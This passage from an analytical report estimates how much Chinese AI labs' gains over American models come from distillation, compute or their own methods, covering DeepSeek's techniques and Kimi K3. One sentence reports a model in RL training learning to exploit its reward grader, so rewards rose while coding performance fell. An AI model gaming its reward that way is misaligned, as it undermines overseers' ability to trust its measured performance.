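Epoch AI's first broader example is Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's open model. It outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, which for models of equal size means about a sixth of the compute. Olmo 3's developers used distillation along with other improvements, so Epoch treats 6× as an upper bound on distillation's contribution. If the other improvements reduced the compute needed by 2×, for example, distillation reduced it by 3×. The bound holds only if the rival models were trained without distillation. If they used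 it too, the comparison would capture only part of distillation's effect, which could then exceed 6×.

The second example is OpenAI's "mini" models, smaller versions that OpenAI distills from its main ones. Epoch AI thinks, based on their speed, that they may have several times fewer parameters, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. For the same number of training tokens, a model with a fifth of the parameters needs a fifth of the compute. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed the parameter or training token counts, and if it trained the small models for longer, the saving would be smaller. OpenAI can also use its own models' full probabilities and hidden reasoning, so it should gain more from distillation than an outsider. Epoch AI considers the example optimistic because mini models do clearly worse on some benchmarks.

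From this evidence, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can give "several-fold" gains in compute efficiency across a broad range of skills, but it doubts that the gain reaches tenfold. A range of 2× to 6× is a reasonable reading, though nobody has derived it statistically. Epoch AI's estimate combines a saving in tokens with a saving in parameters, and the student models in both examples are much smaller than a Chinese flagship.

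### What the scaling law adds

A scaling law is an equation that predicts a model's loss (its error in predicting the next token) from the resources used to train it. Busbridge and colleagues fitted one for strict distillation:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d₁ · L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. L̃_S is the loss the student would have reached through ordinary training on the same number of tokens. N is the student's parameter count and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The remaining letters are constants.

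The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect imitation. Training a larger student on more tokens shrinks the penalty, bringing the student's loss closer to the teacher's. A better teacher has a lower loss, but its predictions are harder to imitate, so the penalty is larger. Beyond some point, the penalty grows faster than the teacher's loss falls, and a better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The teacher's size matters only through its loss, so a small teacher and a large one with the same loss should produce equally good students.

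Ordinary training eventually catches up with distillation because it is limited only by the student's size, while distillation is also limited by the teacher. The budget at which distillation loses its advantage is higher for larger students.

The law predicts losses to within about 1%, but it covers only pre-training on English web text with at most 512 billion tokens, and it assumes access to the teacher's full probabilities. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, about 64 times that maximum. The law therefore gives no distillation factor for a Chinese flagship, but it suggests that the factor varies with how strong the teacher is relative to the student and how long the student trains.

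### Can copying replace trial and error?

Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial to Chinese labs' post-training results. The best models now need large-scale RL, and most of RL's compute goes to generating attempts. The model has to generate those attempts itself, because another model's attempts contain different choices and mistakes. A teacher's examples can therefore prepare a model for RL but can't replace RL. Epoch AI agrees that labs that distill will probably still have to build and run RL systems.

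R1-Zero supports this argument. DeepSeek trained it from V3's base model with no worked examples, only problems and a reward for correct answers. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, almost as high as R1's final score. DeepSeek admits that V3's web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which V3 may have learned indirectly. But that data ended in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1, so it can't have included o1's reasoning. If DeepSeek's account is accurate, a Chinese developer with a strong base model could get it to reason without training it on a reasoning model's outputs.

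The case for distillation is that a better start and a stronger grader make RL cheaper. DeepSeek's method shows why the better start that CNAS describes would help. For each question the model makes 16 attempts, and each attempt's reward counts only relative to the average of the 16. When all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from the question. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is

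1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

At p = 0.5% that chance is about 8%, and at 5% it is 56%. If a teacher's examples raised p from 0.5% to 5%, seven times as many questions would be useful. When p is already 20%, the chance is 97%, so raising p further adds little. A teacher should therefore help most with tasks the model almost never completes, such as long software projects, and least with mathematics problems that a strong base model can already sometimes solve.

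Others in the field reply that a lack of early successes seldom holds RL back. Labs struggle more to build varied practice tasks and to write checks that the model can't cheat. They have to do that engineering themselves, though a teacher model can also help, as DeepSeek-V2.5 did by writing test cases.

DeepSeek's results at each stage of R1's training let us compare fine-tuning and RL on the same large base model. DeepSeek calls the intermediate versions Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. Aider-Polyglot tests code editing in several programming languages.

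| Version | Training on V3's base model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Aider-Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL only | 77.9 | 75.8 | 12.2 |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of examples | 59.0 | 66.1 | 6.7 |
| Dev2 | Dev1 plus RL | 74.0 | 70.7 | 25.6 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| R1 | Dev3 plus more RL | 79.8 | 71.5 | 53.3 |

Dev1 reached 59% on AIME after seeing only a few thousand worked solutions, so even a small amount of copying can help a lot. RL then added 15 points. The versions that started from examples finished about level with R1-Zero on mathematics and behind it on GPQA. The results were very different on Aider-Polyglot, a coding benchmark. R1-Zero scored only 12.2%, while fine-tuning on the larger set, which included software-engineering examples, raised a later version's score from 25.6% to 44.8%. DeepSeek had done little RL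 on software engineering because each attempt took so long to check. Examples thus helped most where RL was difficult, and software engineering is also what Moonshot and MiniMax mainly wanted from Claude.

Fine-tuning a model on good data before RL may greatly reduce the compute that RL needs. R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours to train, while R1 took less than half as many, with 41,000 for training and 5,000 to create the fine-tuning data. DeepSeek had to train R1-Zero first to get that data, but a developer with an outside teacher model could have skipped the 101,000 chip-hours. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek trained the two models for somewhat different purposes.

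In early 2025 such a saving hardly affected the total. R1-Zero, R1 and the data together took 147,000 chip-hours, only about 5% of the total once the 2.8 million for V3 are included. RL now takes a much larger share of the compute. If post-training would use a share s of the total without a teacher, and the teacher makes it k times cheaper, the gain in overall compute is

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

| Post-training's share without a teacher | 2.5 times cheaper | 10 times cheaper |
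|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03× | 1.05× |
| 50% | 1.4× | 1.8× |
| 90% | 2.2× | 5.3× |

Savings on post-training can therefore produce a several-fold gain only if post-training takes up most of the budget and the teacher makes it much cheaper. A larger gain would have to come from better pre-training data, or from skills the developer couldn't have produced through RL at a reasonable cost.

Recent experiments on small models mostly support using a teacher before RL. *DeReason* (2026) compares fine-tuning and RL on the same problems. Fine-tuning did better as the number of problems grew, even though the answers came from a moderately capable model rather than a frontier one. A developer might therefore get much of the benefit from an open-weight teacher. However, the base model was small, so it had trouble finding good solutions on its own.

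*SPEAR* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate a teacher on part of a mathematics dataset, then trained it with RL on the rest. A small share of imitation improved the final result, but larger shares made it worse, probably because the model stuck too closely to the teacher's solutions and explored less. More imitation also left fewer problems for RL, which could explain part of the decline. The RL stage also used guidance from the teacher's solutions, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effects of imitation from those of trial and error.

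The Chinese social-media company Xiaohongshu ran into the starting problem when it trained a model to judge search results. According to *Optimizing Generative Ranking Relevance via Reinforcement Learning in Xiaohongshu Search* (2025), RL without preparation was unstable, and the model often failed to follow its instructions. The company fixed this by first fine-tuning the model on reasoning from stronger models, keeping only examples that reached the right conclusion. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a paper on shortening models' reasoning, reports that imitation failed on its own but could be useful preparation for RL.

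There is less evidence on how much a stronger model helps as a grader. When DeepSeek used a model to reward helpfulness during RL, the rewards kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, because the model being trained had learned to exploit the grader's weaknesses. DeepSeek therefore used such rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final RL stage. A stronger grader should be harder to fool, which would allow longer training on tasks like writing, where no program can check the answer. But DeepSeek didn't test one, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

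A teacher model can also give feedback on every token the student generates. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) reports that this adds little overhead to each RL step, and that shorter answers can save more than the feedback adds. The method requires the teacher's token probabilities, so a Chinese developer can use it with an open-weight teacher or its own models but not with Claude.

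A developer could settle the dispute by training the same large base model four times, continuing each run until its scores stopped rising. The runs would cover every combination of using or not using a teacher to supply the starting examples and to grade. Wherever the teacher was left out, the developer's own previous model would do the job, since that is the realistic alternative. If all four runs reached the same scores, the teacher would only save compute, and the saving would be the difference in compute between runs. If the runs without the teacher leveled off lower, it would be contributing something that trial and error can't replace. Scores seem to converge in mathematics, judging by R1-Zero and R1. Long software tasks would be a better test, because RL takes a lot of compute there and grading is hard.

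### Where the gains stop

In the R1 experiments, small students fell well short of the teacher. Shrinking the student from 7 billion to 1.5 billion parameters lowered the AIME score by 27 points, while shrinking it from 32 billion to 14 billion lowered it by only three. These comparisons aren't perfectly matched, because the two smallest Qwen students started from versions specialized in mathematics. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student could be a hundred times smaller than its teacher and have the same broad set of skills.

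Size should matter much less for flagship models. When DeepSeek fine-tuned V3's full-size base model on the 800,000 examples, the resulting model, Dev3, scored 78.1% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student. Dev3 even did slightly better than Dev2, the version that had written most of its reasoning examples. This contradicts Interconnected, which claims that a student model can never be more capable than its teacher. Dev3 could surpass Dev2 because DeepSeek removed Dev2's wrong answers before training Dev3. Similarly, Lambert says Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus partly because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus.

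Distillation also helps less as the student approaches the teacher, because fewer of the teacher's answers are better than the student's own. A skill becomes less worth distilling once many models have it. Lambert considered Claude's ability to carry out long tasks with tools well worth distilling, but expected other models to catch up within months, as they had in mathematics.

A teacher model's test scores are a poor guide to how much a student model will learn from it. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* compares two teachers of similar accuracy, one of which had learned to give shorter answers. The student of the teacher with shorter answers did worse. If this also holds for fine-tuning on text, American developers can reduce what others learn from their models by showing only summaries of the reasoning, without making the answers worse for customers.

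Distilled skills can also be narrow. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests but scored about half as high as GPT-4o on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. Epoch AI warns that developers may optimize distilled models for particular benchmarks. *Sequential Beats Joint* (2026) does not use puzzles generated from templates to measure the benefit of fine-tuning, because a student can score well on them by memorizing patterns without learning to reason. A compute-equivalent gain calculated from one popular benchmark therefore probably overstates how much distillation improves a model's general capability.

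## Estimating algorithmic innovation

An analyst can estimate what a developer's methods contributed in two ways. One is to add up individual improvements using ablations, which are experiments that train a model with and without a single change. The other is to subtract compute and distillation from the total gain and take the residual. An ablation usually compares a new method with an older public one, while the residual compares the Chinese developer's methods with whatever the American developer used. With perfect measurements, the two would be related by

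residual = (Chinese gain over public methods) / (American gain over public methods)

If Chinese methods were six times as efficient as the public ones and American methods twice as efficient, the residual would be 6 / 2, or 3×. Chinese developers publish many of the experiments needed to estimate the Chinese figure, and DeepSeek's are the best known.

### What DeepSeek's methods save

When a language model writes, its attention step uses two lists of numbers, called the key and the value, for each earlier token. The model keeps these in a cache to avoid recalculating them. The cache grows with every token and can fill a chip's memory. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses each token's key and value into one much shorter list and stores only that. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a cache of 70 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3, compared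 with 328 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B and 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3's cache would take up about 7 gigabytes, compared with 33 for Qwen and 52 for Llama.

These comparisons aren't ablations, because the three models also differ in size and design. Developers had already shrunk the cache by making several parts of the attention step share keys and values. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that this sharing made models perform worse, whereas MLA performs better than ordinary attention.

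MLA mainly lowers the cost of running a model, by shrinking the cache the model keeps as it generates text. Pre-training needs no cache because the text already exists and the model can process all of it at once. In RL, the model writes its own attempts, and a smaller cache lets each chip work on more of them at a time. The saving is in memory, so an estimate that counts only operations leaves it out.

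The mixture-of-experts design directly reduces the computation needed for training, because each token passes through only a few of the model's many small subnetworks, or experts. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3 takes 250 billion operations per token. Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token, takes 2,448 billion, almost ten times as many, but Meta also used different data and training methods.

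Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) made a fairer comparison in *DeepSeekMoE* by training a mixture-of-experts model on the same 2 trillion tokens as DeepSeek's ordinary 7-billion-parameter model. It performed about as well with 40% of the computation, a gain of 2.5×. In a preliminary test, a larger version matched DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model with 28.5% of the computation, a gain of 3.5×, or possibly with 18.2%, which would be a gain of 5.5×.

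The mixture of experts dates from the early 1990s, and Google had used it in large language models before DeepSeek did. DeepSeek made two changes. First, it split each expert into several smaller ones and activated more of them. Choosing two of 16 experts allows 120 combinations, while choosing eight of 64 experts a quarter the size allows 4.4 billion for the same computation. Second, it had a few experts process every token, so that the others don't all have to learn the same common knowledge. Dai and colleagues credit an earlier paper with the prototype of the second change. Their small model with both changes matched a version of Google's design with 1.5 times as many expert parameters and 1.5 times the computation. DeepSeek's own contribution may therefore be about 1.5× of the 2.5×, or 44% on a log scale, although the two experiments used models of different sizes.

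DeepSeek's third method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes RL cheaper. The usual method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model to predict how much reward an attempt will earn, so that the first model can learn from attempts that turn out better or worse than expected. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* notes that this second model is typically as large as the first. GRPO, the method behind R1's groups of 16 attempts, drops the second model and scores each attempt within its group:

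advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of four attempts succeeds and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58. Training then makes the successful attempt more probable and the others less probable.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO and describes its saving in training resources as significant. The paper's RL stage raised a small model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 46.8% to 51.7%, but that result doesn't separate GRPO's advantage over PPO from the benefit of RL itself. By a rough count, generating a token and training the model on it takes eight operations per parameter, and training PPO's second model takes another six, so dropping the second model would cut the total from 14 to eight, a gain of 1.75×. The real gain could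 be smaller, because GRPO needs many attempts at each question (*DeepSeekMath* used 64).

| Method | What it reduces | Size of the saving | Cost it mainly lowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLA | Memory for the cache | 4.7× to 7.3× less than two other models | Running, including generation in RL |
| Mixture of experts | Operations per token | 2.5× over an ordinary design, 1.5× over Google's | Training and running |
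| GRPO | The second model in RL | Perhaps 1.75× | RL |

### Why the savings don't multiply

The largest figures for the three methods (7.3, 9.8 and 1.75) can't meaningfully be multiplied into a single gain of about 125×, because the first applies to memory, the second to operations per token and the third only to RL. Cutting RL compute by a factor of 1.75 improves overall efficiency by only 1.02× if RL takes 5% of the total compute, and by 1.27× if it takes half.

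Gundlach and colleagues found that even savings in the same resource can overlap. One likely reason is that several changes fix the same problem, such as unstable training, so once one is in place the others help less. Most of the changes they tested improved efficiency by less than 2× on their own, and using different schedules for the size of the training steps made almost no difference.

Some innovations don't appear in these calculations. One is DeepSeek's use of 8-bit numbers, which let its chips perform more operations per hour. An analyst who measures training compute in operations will count the extra operations as more compute, even though DeepSeek's engineers had to find a way to keep the less precise arithmetic from harming the model.

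### How fast efficiency improves everywhere

A Chinese model often matches an American one that is several months old, and the whole field has become more efficient in those months. An analyst therefore needs the field's background rate of progress to estimate how much of the residual comes from training later.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated this rate using the method behind the ECI. They assumed that

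capability = k · log(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b reflects the quality of a developer's methods and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since models of the same generation share methods and data but differ in compute. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by

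e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6× a year

The range is wide, from 1× to 50×, mostly because k is uncertain. Llama 2 implies about 4× a year and Llama 3.1 about 20×, and the researchers don't know why the two differ so much.

The 6× estimate excludes distilled models because its equation counts only the final training run and would attribute the teacher's contribution to better methods. This exclusion makes the estimate more suitable for separating innovation from distillation. But researchers can exclude a model only if they know it was distilled, which is difficult to determine for Chinese flagship models.

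The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, measured the yearly fall in the compute needed to catch up with existing models. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute any developer needed to reach each of several levels on the Artificial Analysis index between 2023 and 2025. That compute fell by 16× a year at the median level and by about 60× in a weighted average. These figures include the effects of distillation and of knowing that someone has already reached the level, so they don't measure innovation alone.

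The results for individual levels range from 2× to 30,000× a year. In the LessWrong comments on MIRI's full post, a critic argued that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, had inflated the average. Removing them lowered the average only to 44× and left the median at 16×, and the critic withdrew the objection. Two of the remaining objections are that newer models may be better tuned to the benchmarks and that reasoning models need less training only because they cost more to run. The post's author expects about 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

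The next table shows how much efficiency a developer would gain by training later, if it could use all the new methods.

| Yearly rate | After four months | After seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.3× | 1.5× |
| 6× | 1.8× | 2.8× |
| 16× | 2.5× | 5.0× |
| 60× | 3.9× | 10.9× |

When a developer matches a seven-month-old model with a tenth of the compute, the share of the saving left to explain depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling. If it falls 6× a year, a factor of 3.5 remains unexplained. If it falls 60× a year, that trend accounts for the whole saving, but distillation could then be most of the explanation.

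Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of algorithmic progress whose ranges together run from 1.1× to 300× a year. Its author guesses 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He also notes that one of his earlier studies assumed that all labs have equally good methods and data at any given time, which he calls clearly false. This assumption is a fundamental flaw when comparing Chinese and American labs, because it rules out the differences in methods and data that the comparison is meant to measure.

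He also doubts that most of this progress comes from algorithms. OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of 10× a year would make V3's methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs aren't very different. Better data, including data written by other models, probably explains much of the gain. But some studies that try to exclude distillation and synthetic data still find rapid progress, so this explanation may not be enough.

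### Gains that grow with compute

Another explanation is that a few old ideas become more valuable as developers use more compute. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their small experiments to the training budgets of 2023 and found a total gain of 3,360× over the LSTM. Switching to the transformer accounts for 352× and a better balance between model size and data for 3.7×, which together make up 88% of the total on a log scale. All the other changes they included together account for only 2.6×.

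A developer can use extra compute to train a larger model or to train on more text, so the balance between the two matters. Under an influential rule from 2020, a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model about 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, researchers at Google DeepMind found that both should grow at about the same rate, which means roughly threefold each. The two rules diverge further as compute grows, so developers with more compute gain more from correcting the 2020 rule's mistake.

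The 88% figure depends on extrapolating far beyond the experiments, whose models had at most 29 million parameters. Epoch AI objects that the study projects its results across five orders of magnitude of compute. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two designs' slopes by 25%, the total gain ranged from 485× to almost 36,000×. Another method of varying it gave a range of 17× to 2 million×. The two main changes accounted for most of the gain in every case.

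If they are right, developers with less compute benefit less from the same algorithmic idea. Their fitted slopes imply that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows roughly with the 0.39th power of compute, so a developer with a tenth of the compute gets an advantage 2.4 times smaller. Chinese labs and their competitors all use transformers already, so this difference is part of the effect of the tenfold compute gap and shouldn't be counted as a separate handicap.

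A shortage of compute hurts independent innovation more than imitation. A lab that can run only small tests might wrongly discard an idea that helps only at a large scale, and such an idea would widen the gap between labs with more and less compute even if everybody could read about it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by University of Chicago researchers, who found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. A Chinese lab could still adopt such an idea once an American lab had shown that it works.

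### What counts as independent

MLA and GRPO are original work by ordinary standards, even though GRPO is a variation on an American method. Credit is harder to assign when a developer rebuilds something whose details are secret. OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024 but did not publish its training method. Several other labs had reasoning models within months, and Epoch AI notes that some used several times less training compute. DeepSeek had to work out how to train R1, but it already knew that a model could learn to reason this way and that the result would be worth the cost.

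In an accounting share, such work counts toward the developer's own methods, because OpenAI supplied no compute and, as far as anyone knows, no training data for the reasoning. Much of the credit would go to OpenAI in a counterfactual estimate if DeepSeek would otherwise have tried the idea a year or two later.

Epoch AI gives an example from biology of how closely a developer can match another's model by rebuilding it. A small academic team knew only the outline of the design of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, but nearly matched its performance within seven months. The team's program scored about 80% on a standard measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and probably took about half the compute to train.

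The choice of what to build can also come from abroad. A source told the newsletter AI Under Heaven that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if ChatGPT hadn't appeared. The newsletter argues that Chinese labs lead the world in research on efficiency but use it mostly to build products that imitate American ones. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, similarly criticizes Chinese breakthroughs for making models more efficient without developing their underlying principles.

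Published methods are easier to account for because both sides can use them, so they affect the comparison only if one side adopts them earlier or applies them better. Staff who change employers can also bring unpublished methods, but nobody has measured how much this contributes. Epoch AI expects this movement to benefit American labs at least as much as Chinese ones. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs, and most Chinese AI researchers who join American institutions stay there.

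Chinese developers also build on each other's work. People in the industry told the newsletter AI Proem that Moonshot had built Kimi K2.5 on DeepSeek-V3 and Zhipu had built GLM-5 on DeepSeek-V3.2. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* presents these claims as unverified and gives some evidence against simple copying. According to Nvidia, Moonshot made K2.5 by training its own Kimi K2 base model on about 15 trillion more tokens, and Zhipu built its own RL software for GLM-5.

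A model "built on" DeepSeek may reuse only its network design, or it may start from its weights. Copying the design saves a lab research, but the lab still has to do its own pre-training. Starting from the weights saves the pre-training too, so an analyst has to add DeepSeek's compute to the total. Otherwise, the residual includes the effect of that compute and overstates the lab's efficiency. DeepSeek's ideas count as independent innovation in an estimate for China as a whole, but not in one for Moonshot alone.

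Some of the residual may also come from purchased data, which is neither distilled from a model nor the result of a Chinese innovation. AI Proem heard that American labs pay around $10 million for expert-labeled data with a month or two of exclusivity, after which Chinese labs buy part of it for $1 million to $2 million.

### Does scarcity help or hurt?

Epoch AI argues that innovation and copying do little to close a tenfold compute gap, because they would narrow it only if they helped followers more than leaders. Leaders can run more experiments, pay more for talent and gain more from methods that improve with scale. Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google, though Epoch AI concedes that finding them may not have required much compute.

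Copying a known method still takes time, since a new training run might take three months and the leaders improve further in the meantime. Epoch AI also takes MiniMax's and Zhipu's spending on experiments as a sign that they still need to do their own research despite copying.

The counterargument is that scarcity forces a developer to be efficient. A lab with few chips has more to gain from a risky idea that could save a lot of compute, while a leader preparing an enormous training run may prefer a proven method because failure would be expensive. Epoch AI accepts this argument but thinks the leaders' advantages are probably greater.

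DeepSeek's record fits both views. MLA and the finer-grained experts are what one would expect from a lab short of chips, and they clearly save resources. But the largest saving, in cache memory, lowers the cost of running a model more than the cost of pre-training it. DeepSeek also published both methods, so they give it a lasting advantage in training only if American labs are slow to adopt them or have nothing as good. Scarcity can also push labs away from innovation. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that shortages of chips and good data had led some labs to distill Claude instead of building what they needed themselves.

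### The missing American baseline

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish few details of how they train their best models, so the denominator of the fraction at the start of this section is unknown. Suppose published ablations show that a Chinese developer's methods are 4× as efficient as public ones. The ablations would be the same however efficient the American leader's secret methods are. If those are also 4× as efficient as public ones, the Chinese methods explain why the developer's model is good but not why it is close to the frontier. If the American methods are only 2× as efficient, the Chinese developer has a real advantage of 2×. If they are 8× as efficient, it has a disadvantage of 2×, and distillation or uncounted compute must have made up for that as well.

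American open-weight models help only a little. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which took about as much compute to train. Because gpt-oss-20b scored much better on a general knowledge test, Epoch inferred that efficiency had improved by 2× to 5× a year. But a model's weights reveal only its network design, not its training data or procedure, and OpenAI may keep its best methods for its closed models. Chinese developers' own claims, such as Moonshot's claim of a 2.5× efficiency gain for Kimi K3, can't provide this missing information, because Moonshot doesn't know what methods OpenAI and Anthropic use.

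An analyst comparing a Chinese developer with American ones therefore has to rely on the residual and can use ablations only as a check. If the residual is 10× and the Chinese developer's published improvements could plausibly explain 3×, the remaining factor of 3.3 must come from unpublished methods, better data, underestimated compute or distillation, or inefficient training by the American developer.

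## A worked estimate for Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and released its weights and technical report 11 days later. K3 is a useful test case because Moonshot has published the sizes of K3 and its predecessor, K2, and because American officials have accused the company of distilling Claude to build it. The most important missing number is how much text Moonshot trained K3 on.

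### What Moonshot has disclosed

The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active for each token. K2, from July 2025, has 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, according to Moonshot's report on that model. K3 therefore does more than three times as much computation per token. Moonshot pre-trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens but has given no total for K3, and Nvidia, which also offers the model, lists the size of its training data as undisclosed.

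Moonshot claims that K3 improves "overall scaling efficiency" by about 2.5× over K2. According to the launch post on the Kimi website, the gain comes from changes to the model's design together with "refined training and data recipes".

One of the design changes is Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). Ordinary attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. KDA instead keeps a table of numbers, S, whose size never changes. Each token supplies a key k, which determines where to look in the table, and a value v to store there. The layer then updates the table in two steps:

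S′ = Diag(α) · S

S_new = S′ + β · k · (v − S′ᵀk)ᵀ

In the first step, old information fades. The list α contains a number between 0 and 1 for each row of the table, so some rows can fade faster than others. In the second step, the layer looks up what the table already holds for the key (S′ᵀk) and writes only the difference between that and the new value, with a strength set by β.

K3 uses KDA in three of every four attention layers and DeepSeek's MLA in the fourth. The MLA layers can still look back at any earlier token, and only they need a cache that grows with the text. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that KDA cut memory use by up to 75% in an experimental Moonshot model from 2025.

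Some outside evidence suggests that KDA also makes models better. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes another developer's model, compares KDA with Gated DeltaNet, a similar method used in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next that lets each table fade at only one rate. In models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, switching to KDA lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by two to six points. These models are much smaller than K3, but their developers had no obvious reason to favor Moonshot.

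The second change, Attention Residuals, affects how information passes through K3's 93 layers. In most networks, each layer receives the sum of all the earlier layers' outputs, which dilutes the contribution of any one layer. K3 groups its layers into eight blocks, and each layer can draw more from some earlier blocks than from others. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, a model with Attention Residuals matched a standard one while using 20% less training compute. That is a 1.25× gain, or about a quarter of the claimed 2.5× on a log scale.

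K3 also has 896 experts and uses 16 of them for each token. The experts work on a compressed version of the token's data. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, from the newsletter genaiassembling, traces MLA to DeepSeek, along with part of the expert design and the method for spreading work evenly among the experts. In an estimate for Moonshot alone, these count as methods the company adopted and refined.

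### How capable K3 is

scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for K3, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2, from results that Epoch AI and Moonshot had published within days of the launch. That puts K3 just above OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and gives the backward-looking lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months mentioned earlier. Comparing the American and Chinese trend lines instead of individual models gives 6.1 months.

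Other early assessments were similar. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, estimated in *On Kimi K3* that the lag was at least four months and most likely six. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought that in coding sessions K3 matched the best public models from the first quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Moonshot concedes that K3 trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

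K3 does best at building web pages and at office work. It ranked first for front-end code based on human preferences, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. It came second to Fable 5 on a private test of knowledge work described in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), but it took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8.

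The 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose favored these strengths. scaling01 counted 24 that tested vision or agentic work (tasks in which the model acts over many steps with tools), none that tested cyber skills, and none that seriously tested mathematics. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, Epoch AI measured about 39% for K3, while some American models scored close to 90%. K3 also did worse on FrontierMath than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

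Two government bodies, the UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3's cyber skills on two kinds of task (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how far it gets toward a working attack. The Last Ones is a simulated company network that the model has to take over. Doing so requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

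| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | 24% | significantly higher |
| ExploitBench, flaws turned into full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its 10 attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI call the results preliminary, and their estimate of K3's overall cyber capability is based only on ExploitBench, but Moonshot's own tests are consistent with them. The newsletter arxiviq reports in its review *Kimi K3* that K3 found 16 previously unknown flaws in open-source software but failed to produce a working attack in 75% of one set of difficult cases.

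The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) suggests that the weaknesses in mathematics and cyber skills could be signs of distillation. They could equally reflect what Moonshot chose to work on. The cyber gap is also weak evidence of how much Moonshot distilled, because UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, while ordinary customers get versions that refuse many cyber requests. Moonshot could therefore have distilled Claude heavily and still learned little about attacking software.

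### Dividing the gain over K2

The calculation below illustrates the shares for K3 by comparing it with K2. It uses assumed ranges where Moonshot has published no number, so its results are only estimates.

The usual formula of 6 × active parameters × tokens gives K2's pre-training compute:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations

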